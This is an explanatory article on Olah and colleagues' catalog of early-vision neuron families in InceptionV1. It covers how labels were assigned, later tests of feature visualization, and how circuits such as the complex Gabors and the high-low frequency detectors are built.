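# The Circuits thread's catalog of early vision neuron families in InceptionV1

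## What was cataloged, and how each neuron got its label

InceptionV1 is a neural network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a catalog of the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers. They grouped the neurons into families by the simple patterns they detect, such as edges, colors, textures and curves, and diagrammed how some neurons build on earlier ones. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts.

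The catalog is part of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill that set out to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Distill presented the series as early-stage exploratory research. The team began with early vision, the layers nearest the input, because those layers have fairly few neurons and their circuits are only a few steps from the pixels.

### The network

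*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing the contents of photographs, with a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. It has 22 layers with learned parameters and takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with red, green and blue values.

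A convolutional neuron is a small grid of learned numbers, its weights, which the network applies at every position of the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. If the total is negative, it becomes zero, a step known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. What remains is the neuron's activation at that position. For neuron *k* at position (*x*, *y*):

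a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ W_k(i, j, c) · v(x+i, y+j, c))

The sum runs over the cells (*i*, *j*) of the grid and the input channels *c*. In the first layer, the channels are the three colors, so a 7×7 filter has 147 weights. In every later layer, each channel is the output of one neuron in the previous layer. Activity in that earlier neuron at a given relative position excites the later neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The catalog counts a filter as one neuron, however many positions it is applied to. Each of the 64 neurons in the first layer produces a 112×112 map of activations.

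| Layer | Filters | Neurons | Size of activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | 1×1 (64), 3×3 (128), 5×5 (32), pooling (32) | 256 | 28×28 |
| mixed3b | 1×1 (128), 3×3 (192), 5×5 (96), pooling (64) | 480 | 28×28 |

The widths match the ones Szegedy and colleagues published, and they sum to 1,056. The last two layers are Inception modules, the design that gave the network its name. Each module runs four branches in parallel and stacks their outputs. Large filters over many channels require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches start with a bottleneck, a set of 1×1 filters that reduces the number of channels. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch reduces 192 channels to 16 before applying the large filters. The fourth branch takes the largest value in each neighborhood (max pooling) and then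 applies 1×1 filters.

The count of 1,056 leaves out the 272 bottleneck filters inside the two modules but includes conv2d1, even though Szegedy and colleagues listed that layer as the same kind of reduction step.

### Families and circuits

In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, often different orientations. Such a family is equivariant, meaning that transforming the input shifts the response from one member to another. When the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. A neuron is invariant to a change if its response stays the same, as when an edge detector responds equally whichever side of the edge is dark.

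Some families differ in the spatial frequency they respond to, which is how densely a pattern repeats across the image. Fine texture such as grass has a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus background has a low one.

A circuit is a set of neurons and the weights that connect them, which the team read as a small algorithm. This reading depends on the neurons' labels. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared an unlabeled network to code whose variables have all lost their meaning, and argued that nobody can make sense of the weights without first understanding the neurons they connect. First-layer weights are the exception, because they attach directly to colors and anyone can view them as a picture.

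### The labeling procedure

For each neuron the team drew on four main kinds of evidence, plus other analysis where it seemed worthwhile.

The first was feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen neuron's activation, until the image activates the neuron strongly. Olah and colleagues valued the method because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. If a photograph of a dog's head activates a neuron, the photograph alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the eyes and how much from the fur around them.

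Dataset examples are real images that activate the neuron. They help because an optimized image may show only one facet of what a neuron responds to, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) warned in *Feature Visualization*. Real images can reveal a second, unrelated kind of stimulus, and researchers can also look at images that activate the neuron only moderately.

The other two kinds of evidence come from the weights. Incoming weights show how a neuron combines the previous layer's neurons, so a supposed circle detector should combine curves arranged in a ring. Outgoing weights show which neurons in the next layer use it and for what. A label gains support when all four kinds of evidence agree. *Zoom In* lists three further tests that the team ran on its curve detectors: drawing artificial curves, rotating the stimuli, and setting the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. These take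 much more work, and the team did not run them on most of the 1,056 neurons.

To draw a circuit, the team showed a neuron next to the neurons in the previous layer to which it has the strongest weights. In a 3×3 layer, nine weights connect each pair of neurons, one for each relative position, so the team ranked connections by the L2 norm of their weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm measures the size of a connection regardless of whether it excites or inhibits.

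The bottlenecks complicate the picture, because a neuron in a 3×3 or 5×5 branch has no direct weights to the previous layer at all. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and treated the product as one connection:

W(i, j, c) = Σ B(c, m) · S(i, j, m)

Here *B* holds the weights from input channel *c* to bottleneck filter *m*, *S* holds the weights from that filter to the neuron, and the sum runs over the bottleneck filters. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) called the results expanded weights. They recommended skipping bottlenecks this way because filters that compress so much information are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For the pooling branch, they copied each weight across the whole pooling neighborhood.

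Expanded weights are an approximation because the product ignores the ReLU between the two steps, and this omission can matter. Voss and colleagues gave the example of a boundary detector that responds to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites it by one route and inhibits it by another, so the two products cancel and the expanded weights make the texture appear to have no influence.

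Choosing the largest weights also leaves a long tail of small ones out of the diagrams, and Voss and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much those small weights matter. Partly for this reason, readers of the catalog could click on any neuron and see its connections to 50 neurons in the previous layer and 50 in the next. The team meant this as a safeguard against cherry-picking, because a few tidy circuits are weak evidence about the other thousand neurons. The safeguard is only partial, since 50 neurons is most of the 64 in conv2d0 but under a fifth of the 256 in mixed3a.

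### How much the labels claim

The team described the families as ad hoc and human-defined, meant mainly to help researchers find their way around. It suspected that some families are "real", but called many others categories of convenience or categories in which it had low confidence. *Curve Detectors* (Nick Cammarata and colleagues) and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Ludwig Schubert and colleagues) each cover a single family, while many neurons got only a few minutes of cursory study. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. This estimate is the team's judgment of its own labels. The team did not test agreement by having outsiders label the same neurons independently.

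An automatic method for labeling neurons already existed. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, and compared each neuron with 1,197 such concepts. Their program, often called Net Dissect, marks the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It scores each concept by dividing the area where these regions overlap the outlined concept by the total area the two cover. It then labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

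Olah's team compared its labels with Net Dissect's automatic labels and often found the automatic ones unconvincing in mixed3b. For neurons that looked from their dataset examples like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, Net Dissect reported a weak correlation with something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly recognize. Unit 372 correlated best with "cat", but to the team it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

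Net Dissect's method makes such errors likely. It assigns labels only from its own vocabulary. Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in position words such as "left" and "top", so the labels don't capture orientation, which defines many early families. The threshold is also low enough that a neuron can get a label when the overlap is only about 4% of the combined area. Because whiskers are part of a cat, a whisker detector can score best on "cat" even if it responds to nothing else about the animal.

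Bau and colleagues' check supports this. They asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet, an older classifier, counting only neurons that raters had found interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer but 37% in the first. For labels written by people, they accepted 91% in the fifth layer and 82% in the first. Hand labeling therefore had the clearest advantage in early layers, the kind the catalog covers, though nobody can rerun it and get the same answer. Automatic labeling has since turned to language models. *LINE* (2026), for example, attaches phrases such as "king penguin" to neurons near the output of newer networks, where everyday nouns fit better.

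### Tests of feature visualization

The visualizations are the most prominent part of the catalog, and several groups have tested how much people learn from such images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the 2017 visualization method on InceptionV1. Participants saw images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts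 did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on neurons picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the aim is to explain how a network handles natural images. They also conceded that they made the task as easy as possible by taking the test images from the extremes of each neuron's range, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

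A follow-up paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. If visualizations show what causes a neuron to respond, people who have seen them should be able to predict the effect of hiding it. The experiment showed 323 crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place and filled with the average color of the pixels it hid, and asked which copy would activate an InceptionV1 neuron more. Participants scored about 68% with visualizations, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images, so the visualizations helped a little, about as much as photographs did.

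Later work has cast doubt on the two-photograph test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran it on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, because people could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. Borowski's participants could do the same, so their accuracies of 82% and 92% probably overstate how well they understood the neurons. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%), so this shortcut does not account for the advantage of photographs.

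Colin and colleagues then asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new image, or to describe it in their own words. Across six newer networks, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network from Meta, but least accurate at locating them. This is a reason to be cautious about any catalog whose authors grade their own understanding.

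Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its visualizations. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and routes them differently, so that visualizing a feather neuron produces a picture of something else. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody suspects such tampering in the catalog, but this raised the question of whether ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image differently.

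To find out, they compared the activations that photographs produced in every layer of InceptionV1 with those produced by visualizations of its output neurons, one for each category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a category's visualization resembled those for photographs of that category about as little as they resembled those for photographs of unrelated things. They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs maximize and minimize a neuron's activation guarantees no better prediction of its other responses than guessing the midpoint of its range. They advised researchers to use visualizations to explore but not to confirm hypotheses, and always to combine them with other methods.

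The experiment followed pictures made for the last layer as they passed through the early ones. It did not test pictures made for early neurons, which have at most four layers beneath them, so it bears only indirectly on the catalog. The proof does apply, since it covers any neuron that an observer knows only by its extremes. But Olah's team also had the weights, the kind of further knowledge that Geirhos and colleagues say a reliable explanation needs.

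Part of the problem may lie in the particular method. Without constraints, the optimization tends to produce noise-like images, so researchers add rules that favor natural-looking ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that these hand-made rules can introduce their own biases. In a study with 58 participants, people found images from *VITAL* (2025), a newer method, easier to interpret than those from earlier techniques.

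Olah's team anticipated some of this, writing in the catalog that a visualization does not capture all of a neuron's behavior. They compared it to a variable name in a computer program, which replaces an arbitrary index with a symbol that people can remember. This is a good defense of the diagrams, where a small picture of a curve is more useful than a number, but a weaker defense of the labels, because the visualizations were also evidence for them and a misleading picture could have led to a wrong name. The team published its sorting of every neuron as data files, so anyone can check a label against the weights and photographs.

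## The families, layer by layer

### conv2d0: Gabor filters and color contrast

InceptionV1's first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and color-contrast detectors, as in every vision model that Olah's team had examined. A Gabor filter is a small striped filter that responds to an edge at one orientation and position. A color-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other, such as orange beside blue. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, relied on the catalog for their count of 28 Gabor filters among the layer's 64 neurons. *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the two families' combined share as 85%. Together, these figures imply 26 or 27 color-contrast detectors and nine or ten neurons in neither family.

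The usual formula for a Gabor filter multiplies a wave by a bell curve that makes it fade toward the edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

Here x′ and y′ are the coordinates after rotation to the filter's angle, and λ is the width of one light-dark cycle. The bell curve has size σ and elongation γ. The phase ψ determines where the light and dark stripes fall.

Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. In the formula, this means adding half a cycle to the phase, which swaps light and dark. The second filter is useful because the ReLU turns negative totals into zero. A filter shown the reverse of its preferred pattern therefore gives the same output as when there is no edge, while its partner responds to the reversed pattern.

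Both families are messier in InceptionV1 than in other models, and their weights only roughly match the ideal patterns. The team suspected that the training signal had not reached the early layers well, but said it had no way of knowing. InceptionV1 predates the adoption of the Adam optimizer and batch normalization, which keeps activations at a steady scale during training. Both techniques make deep networks much easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 from the software library TF-Slim uses batch normalization and has cleaner first-layer weights. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought batch normalization was the likely reason, although comparing two finished networks cannot isolate one cause.

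The split between Gabor filters and color detectors also appears in their connections to the next layer. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of the TF-Slim version, ignored their signs, and computed the main ways the neurons' connections differ. The largest difference separated color neurons from black-and-white ones, so the two groups tend to feed different neurons. The second largest appeared to be spatial frequency. AlexNet's designers had split its early layers into two branches to train it on two processors, and black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch while low-frequency color detectors formed in the other. The same split appears whenever researchers retrain AlexNet.

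### conv2d1: complex Gabors and the union over cases

The second layer has 1×1 filters, so each neuron has a single weight for each conv2d0 neuron and cannot combine inputs from different positions. Dey and colleagues list its families as Gabor, complex Gabor, color contrast, color, multicolor, low frequency and hatch, plus an uncategorized group. Hatch detectors respond to crosshatched textures, which look the same after a quarter turn.

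Complex Gabors take their name from the complex cells of visual neuroscience. Like simple Gabor filters, they detect edges of a particular orientation, but they respond in much the same way whichever side is dark, and the exact position of the edge matters less. They have positive weights to several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of the pairs with opposite signs. If one filter's total is *a*, its partner's total is −*a*. Leaving out the added constants and giving both outputs a weight of 1, the sum is:

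ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|

Suppose an edge that is dark on the left gives *a* = 3. The first filter outputs 3 and its partner outputs 0. If the dark side moves to the right, *a* becomes −3, the first filter outputs 0 and its partner outputs 3. The sum is 3 either way, so the complex Gabor doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The team called this pattern a "union over cases". Separate neurons detect different versions of a feature, and a later neuron adds their outputs so that any version can activate it. Much deeper in the network, the same pattern combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector for dog heads facing either way.

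One pair of filters cannot make the response independent of position. As a striped pattern slides across the pair, *a* varies as cos φ over one full cycle. A single filter outputs zero for half of the cycle. The pair gives |cos φ|, which still drops to zero twice. A second pair with its stripes a quarter cycle away adds |sin φ|, which keeps the total between 1 and about 1.41. The learned filters are less regular, but additional phases fill the gaps in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues also placed a max-pooling step before conv2d1, which adds some tolerance to shifts in position.

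The layer's edge detectors also have negative weights to conv2d0 neurons that detect perpendicular lines, according to *Curve Detectors*. An edge therefore activates them less when perpendicular lines cross it.

Dey and colleagues tested whether an automatic method could recover the properties that vary within these families. They recorded each layer's activations at one random position in each of a million photographs. They then found 16 directions using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in data, and generated images along each one. They expected seven properties from the catalog (the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters, and four pairs of contrasting colors) and found all seven in both layers. An older method, principal component analysis, missed green-red contrast in both layers and Gabor frequency in conv2d0. This is modest support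 for the families, because Dey and colleagues judged the images by eye and already knew what they hoped to find, and they warned of confirmation bias themselves.

### conv2d2: lines and the first shapes

Simple shapes first appear in conv2d2, whose 3×3 filters can combine edges at neighboring positions. About 25% of its 192 neurons are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to the repeated stripes of a Gabor filter. Other neurons detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread out from a point (divergence), and one detects a very tiny circle. Texture and color detectors also make up much of the layer. Some respond to high-frequency, low-frequency or hatch textures, while color center-surround neurons respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. A handful of neurons respond to different textures on the two sides of their field of view.

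The tiny circle detector responds most strongly, in each of the eight outer cells of its 3×3 grid, to edges at a right angle to the line from that cell to the center. These edges are horizontal above and below the center, vertical to the left and right, and diagonal in the corners, so together they form a ring. The divergence detector responds most strongly to edges that lie along the lines from the center, like the spokes of a wheel.

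Color center-surround units use a similar arrangement of color-contrast detectors. A unit that detects green surrounded by purple responds to a change from purple to green on its left and from green to purple on its right, with corresponding changes above and below. Olah and colleagues found that the weights rotate around the center in this way. Combining these orientation-dependent detectors produces a unit that does not depend on orientation.

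Color also helps detect lines. Contrasts of every hue excite a line detector when the color changes across the line and inhibit it when the color changes along the line. This is another union over cases, this time over hues instead of over which side is dark and which is light. The line detector responds to both a red-green border and a blue-orange border, so its activation does not show which colors met there.

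Two types of neuron begin the sequence that leads to the curve detectors. Concentric-curve neurons respond most strongly to several nested curves of the same orientation. Combed edges respond to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it at right angles. Both also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, a response that *Curve Detectors* calls an echo. The layer's shape detectors are generally imprecise. They respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns, and a small curve can activate an edge detector if it runs along the detector's preferred direction.

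### mixed3a: black and white, circles and triangles

The first Inception module has a much wider variety of features than the layers before it. Three years before the catalog, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* had described the whole layer as "some quite interesting textures". The catalog sorts its neurons into many families, including curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, fur precursors, brightness gradients and several kinds of color detector. The layer also has fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other.

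In earlier layers, color-contrast detectors compare a hue with a nearly complementary one. From mixed3a on, many color detectors compare a color with the absence of color, and there are neurons that detect black and white as such. The black-and-white detector has a very simple circuit, in which almost all of the large weights are negative and connect it to color detectors. It computes roughly:

NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR color 3 OR …)

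A ReLU neuron can approximate this with a positive constant and negative weights:

activation = max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − w₃c₃ − …)

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the activations of the color detectors. If *b* is 2 and each *w* is 1, a gray image that activates none of the color detectors gives an activation of 2, and a single color detector with an activation of 2 or more reduces it to zero. The real constant and weights are different, and faint colors weaken the response without eliminating it, so the logical formula is a simplification. The network might use the detector to recognize grayscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

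A related family of nine neurons detects black and white on one side and color on the other. All nine are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. *Branch Specialization* puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million. Later neurons combine members of this family into center-surround units, some with black and white inside and color outside, and others the reverse.

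Small circle detectors combine conv2d2's tiny curves with its tiny circle detector. Curves excite the neuron when they arch over the center, cup it from below, or bend around it at the sides. Some of these neurons respond to eyes, which are often small dark circles at this scale.

Triangle detectors combine ordinary line detectors with line detectors whose preferred line is shifted to one side. Triangles activate them, but their outgoing weights suggest that detecting triangles is not their main function in the network. Later neurons often use them as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other neurons to detect convex boundaries.

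The layer's curve detectors no longer require nested curves. They in many ways resemble the cleaner ones that follow in mixed3b, but they still have echoes.

### mixed3b: complex curves, fur and heads

The last layer in the catalog mixes simple and complex features. It still has many color center-surround units, but it also has crude detectors for very small heads. Its boundary detectors combine several cues to find where one object ends and another begins. Dynamically Typed counted more than a dozen complex categories in this layer.

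Curves are one of mixed3b's main themes. Ten neurons detect plain curves, each centered on a different orientation, and their responses depend little on brightness, texture or color. Olah and colleagues traced four of them, spaced 90 degrees apart, back to mixed3a. A mixed3a curve detector excites the mixed3b detector with the same orientation, at positions along the curve, and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. This inhibition is likely one reason the mixed3b detectors have no echoes, which are responses to curves of the opposite orientation.

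In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the sequence from edges to lines to curves by building a replacement with weights they set by hand. The replacement's responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations, but it lacked their robustness to color and texture. The core of the explanation therefore works as an algorithm, but it omits some of what the learned weights do.

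Other neurons combine curves into more specific shapes:

- Circle detectors combine curves that bend around a common center.
- Evolute detectors combine curves that face away from the center. The team borrowed the term from geometry, where it means something else.
- S-shape detectors respond to two connected curves that bend in opposite directions.
- Spiral detectors respond to curves that wind inward.
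- Divot detectors respond to a sharp curve that sticks out.

*Branch Specialization* counts 30 curve-related neurons in the layer, including the plain curves and some "double curve" detectors that respond to two orientations. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The paper estimates the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰. The 5×5 branch in mixed3a has no curves and specializes in color, which is evidence against the explanation that large filters suit curves better. Voss and colleagues suggested that the clustering reinforces itself during training. Features in the first part of a branch that are useful for building curves would make it easier for the second part to form curve detectors, which would in turn favor better features in the first part. Many of the branch's eye, fur and boundary detectors share components with its curve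 detectors.

Oriented fur detectors respond where fur parts, as hair does on a person's head. In mixed3a, fur precursors respond to hair-like texture running in one direction. A mixed3b neuron has positive weights to different precursors on its two sides, arranged so that their directions converge. Fur that all lies the same way matches only part of this pattern. The circuit probably exists because ImageNet has many dog categories, and it might be of little use in a network trained on buildings.

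Many of the layer's other neurons are hard to describe. Some seem to be early steps toward detectors for particular animal body parts but still respond to many other things, so neither "fur texture" nor "leg" would be accurate. The team left these out of the well-defined families. Uncategorized neurons appear as early as conv2d0, but those in mixed3b are hard to categorize because their features are too complex to describe as edges or textures and not yet specific enough to describe as objects. The neuron may also be the wrong unit to describe. Gorton (2024) reanalyzed these layers with sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, and found that some neurons without a clear meaning help represent features that have one.

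### Changes from layer to layer

The color families change much less across layers than the shape families do. Color contrast is present in all five layers, and center-surround units continue until the seventh or eighth layer of the network. In the clearest cases, each center-surround unit is excited by the previous layer's unit for the same hue and inhibited by units for slightly different hues, so the family persists but distinguishes similar colors more sharply. In the shape families, later neurons combine edges into lines and curves, and then curves into closed figures.

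| Family | Where it appears | What later neurons make from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | conv2d0, conv2d1 | complex Gabors, then lines and tiny curves |
| Color contrast | conv2d0 to mixed3b | center-surround units, color input to lines |
| Lines | from conv2d2 | curves, triangles |
| Curves | from conv2d2 | circles, evolutes, spirals, S-shapes |
| Black and white | from mixed3a | black-and-white center-surround units |
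| Fur precursors | mixed3a | oriented fur detectors |
| High-low frequency | mixed3a | boundary detectors |

Some circuits recur at several sizes. Tiny curves combine into small circles in mixed3a, and the curves of mixed3b combine into large circles in mixed4a, the first layer past the catalog. Evolutes form in the same way at medium and large sizes. Families with a member for each orientation also feed neurons that respond to all orientations, such as circles and center-surround units. Other circuits create new oriented families from inputs with no preferred direction.

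Beyond early vision, rotated copies of neurons become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common. Some neurons also begin to detect objects rather than abstract shapes. Dataset examples show that neuron 406 in mixed4a responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, though it initially looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some odd secondary responses.

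## High-low frequency detectors: how they work and where else they occur

Olah's team had not expected to find mixed3a's fifteen high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture beside coarse texture. They wrote in *Zoom In* that the neurons had confused them at first but seemed simple in retrospect. Curve detectors were easier to anticipate, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and it is easy to imagine how a network could build a curve from edges. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) used the unexpected family to address the worry that studying circuits might explain only neurons whose function people could have guessed.

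### Evidence for the label

A single feature visualization can miss part of what a neuron responds to, so Schubert and colleagues also optimized images in batches with a diversity term, which rewards the images in a batch for differing from one another. Every image still had fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The team was "reasonably confident" that any other pattern the neurons were sensitive to would have left some sign in the images. However, the optimization favors strong responses, so it could still have missed a pattern that activates the neurons only moderately.

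Oddly, the fine-textured side of the visualizations contains only greens and magentas, which the label doesn't reflect. Schubert and colleagues suspected that some of the neurons supplying the high-frequency signal respond slightly to those colors.

The dataset examples came from ImageNet, the network's training set. Many of the crops that most activated neuron 136 show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also responded to crops with no boundary between objects, such as the text of a watermark or an MP3 player where its brushed metal meets its shiny screen. High-low frequency detectors respond to changes in texture, which often but not always mark the edge of an object, so Schubert and colleagues distinguished them from boundary detectors.

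Photographs cannot fully establish that these neurons detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, because a photographed object, such as a hummingbird, also has an outline, colors and a characteristic shape. So the researchers drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, then plotted each neuron's responses as what neuroscientists call tuning curves. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees. A half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, so a different neuron responds. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after a half turn.

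### How the network builds them

Schubert and colleagues considered two explanations of how each detector gets its orientation. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in a particular direction. The mixed3a neurons would then refine these responses, as later curve detectors refine earlier ones, or in the extreme case just pass them on. Alternatively, conv2d2 might contain only neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction. The orientation would then come from where each mixed3a neuron has positive and negative weights.

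The weights support the second explanation. Most of the large weights from conv2d2 to neuron 110 follow one of two patterns: positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The conv2d2 neurons with one pattern generally detect fine textures, and those with the other generally detect coarse ones. The same two groups feed the other high-low frequency detectors, with the weights arranged along different directions. If the detectors had inherited their orientations, each would draw mainly on inputs that already had a matching orientation.

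The weights in each column also tend to follow the proportions 1-2-1, as in the Sobel filter, a classic hand-designed edge detector. A Sobel filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a point from the brightness on the other. A high-low frequency detector similarly compares how fine the texture is on each side.

To check that the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues applied one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple products. For detector *k*, grid cell (*i*, *j*) and conv2d2 neuron *c*, the approximation with two factors is:

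W_k(i, j, c) ≈ S_k,HF(i, j) · h(c) + S_k,LF(i, j) · l(c)

Here *W* holds the expanded weights, and the channel vectors *h* and *l* specify how much each conv2d2 neuron contributes to a factor. The method is "one-sided" because only the channel vectors have to be non-negative, so all the neurons in a factor act in the same direction at any given position. The spatial patterns *S* can have either sign, which lets a factor excite a detector from one position and inhibit it from another.

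Each detector has 1,728 expanded weights from conv2d2, nine for each of its 192 neurons. The factorization replaces them with 18 spatial numbers per detector, plus two channel vectors that all the detectors share. Schubert and colleagues did not report how much of the original weights the factorization leaves out.

Feature visualization of the two factors produced a generic fine texture for one and a generic coarse texture for the other, so the team named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. They then tested the factors on artificial images, each filled with a single frequency at a given angle. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and the angle had little effect on either. Factoring the connections from conv2d1, one layer further back, also gave an HF-factor and an LF-factor.

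A simplified detector with only two positions, left and right, shows how the factors combine. Suppose that its HF weights are (+1, −1) and its LF weights are (−1, +1), with no added constant. If the image is fine on the left and coarse on the right, the HF signal might be (0.9, 0.1) and the LF signal (0.1, 0.9). The total is:

(0.9 − 0.1) + (−0.1 + 0.9) = 1.6

| Image | HF signal (left, right) | LF signal (left, right) | Total | Output after ReLU |
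|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A uniform texture gives zero because it excites the detector on one side and inhibits it equally on the other. In InceptionV1, the two factors' spatial patterns are also nearly opposite in sign.

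The architecture may make the result look cleaner than it otherwise would. The bottleneck between conv2d2 and these neurons already makes the expanded weights a product of a channel part and a spatial part, much like the factorization. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged this, but found similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck. The bottleneck could not have produced exactly two factors by itself, since this branch of mixed3a keeps 96 channels.

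The rejected explanation also appears to fail for neuron 181 in conv2d2, which detects a contrast between two textures and so has a spatial structure that a later neuron could inherit. If neuron 70 in mixed3a inherited that structure, the weights between the two neurons should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the textures meet. Instead, they resemble the weights from ordinary fine-texture neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias. The team tentatively suggested that neuron 181 contributes to the detector by responding more strongly to high frequencies.

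*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al.) uses this circuit to illustrate probably the simplest way to create an oriented family. The inputs have no preferred direction, and the same pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next. The mixed3a neurons that detect black and white on one side and color on the other have the same design, with a general color factor and a black-and-white factor in place of the two frequencies. The connections between early and late curve detectors are harder to describe because both the inputs and the outputs have orientations.

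### What later neurons do with them

In mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors mainly support boundary detectors, which use a change in texture as one cue among several. Neuron 345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives excitation from high-low frequency detectors, edge detectors, color-contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines. Some of the strongest weights to boundary detectors come from ordinary edge detectors, so the frequency cue supplements the edges.

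Boundary detectors respond largely the same way regardless of which side has the finer texture. Neuron 345, for example, has strong positive weights to detectors for a frequency change across a vertical line in either direction. This is a union over cases, like the one that lets complex Gabors respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. In the simplified example, a second detector with all its weights reversed would output 1.6 when the sides are swapped and the first detector outputs zero. A later neuron that adds the two therefore receives 1.6 whichever side is finer, and zero from a uniform texture.

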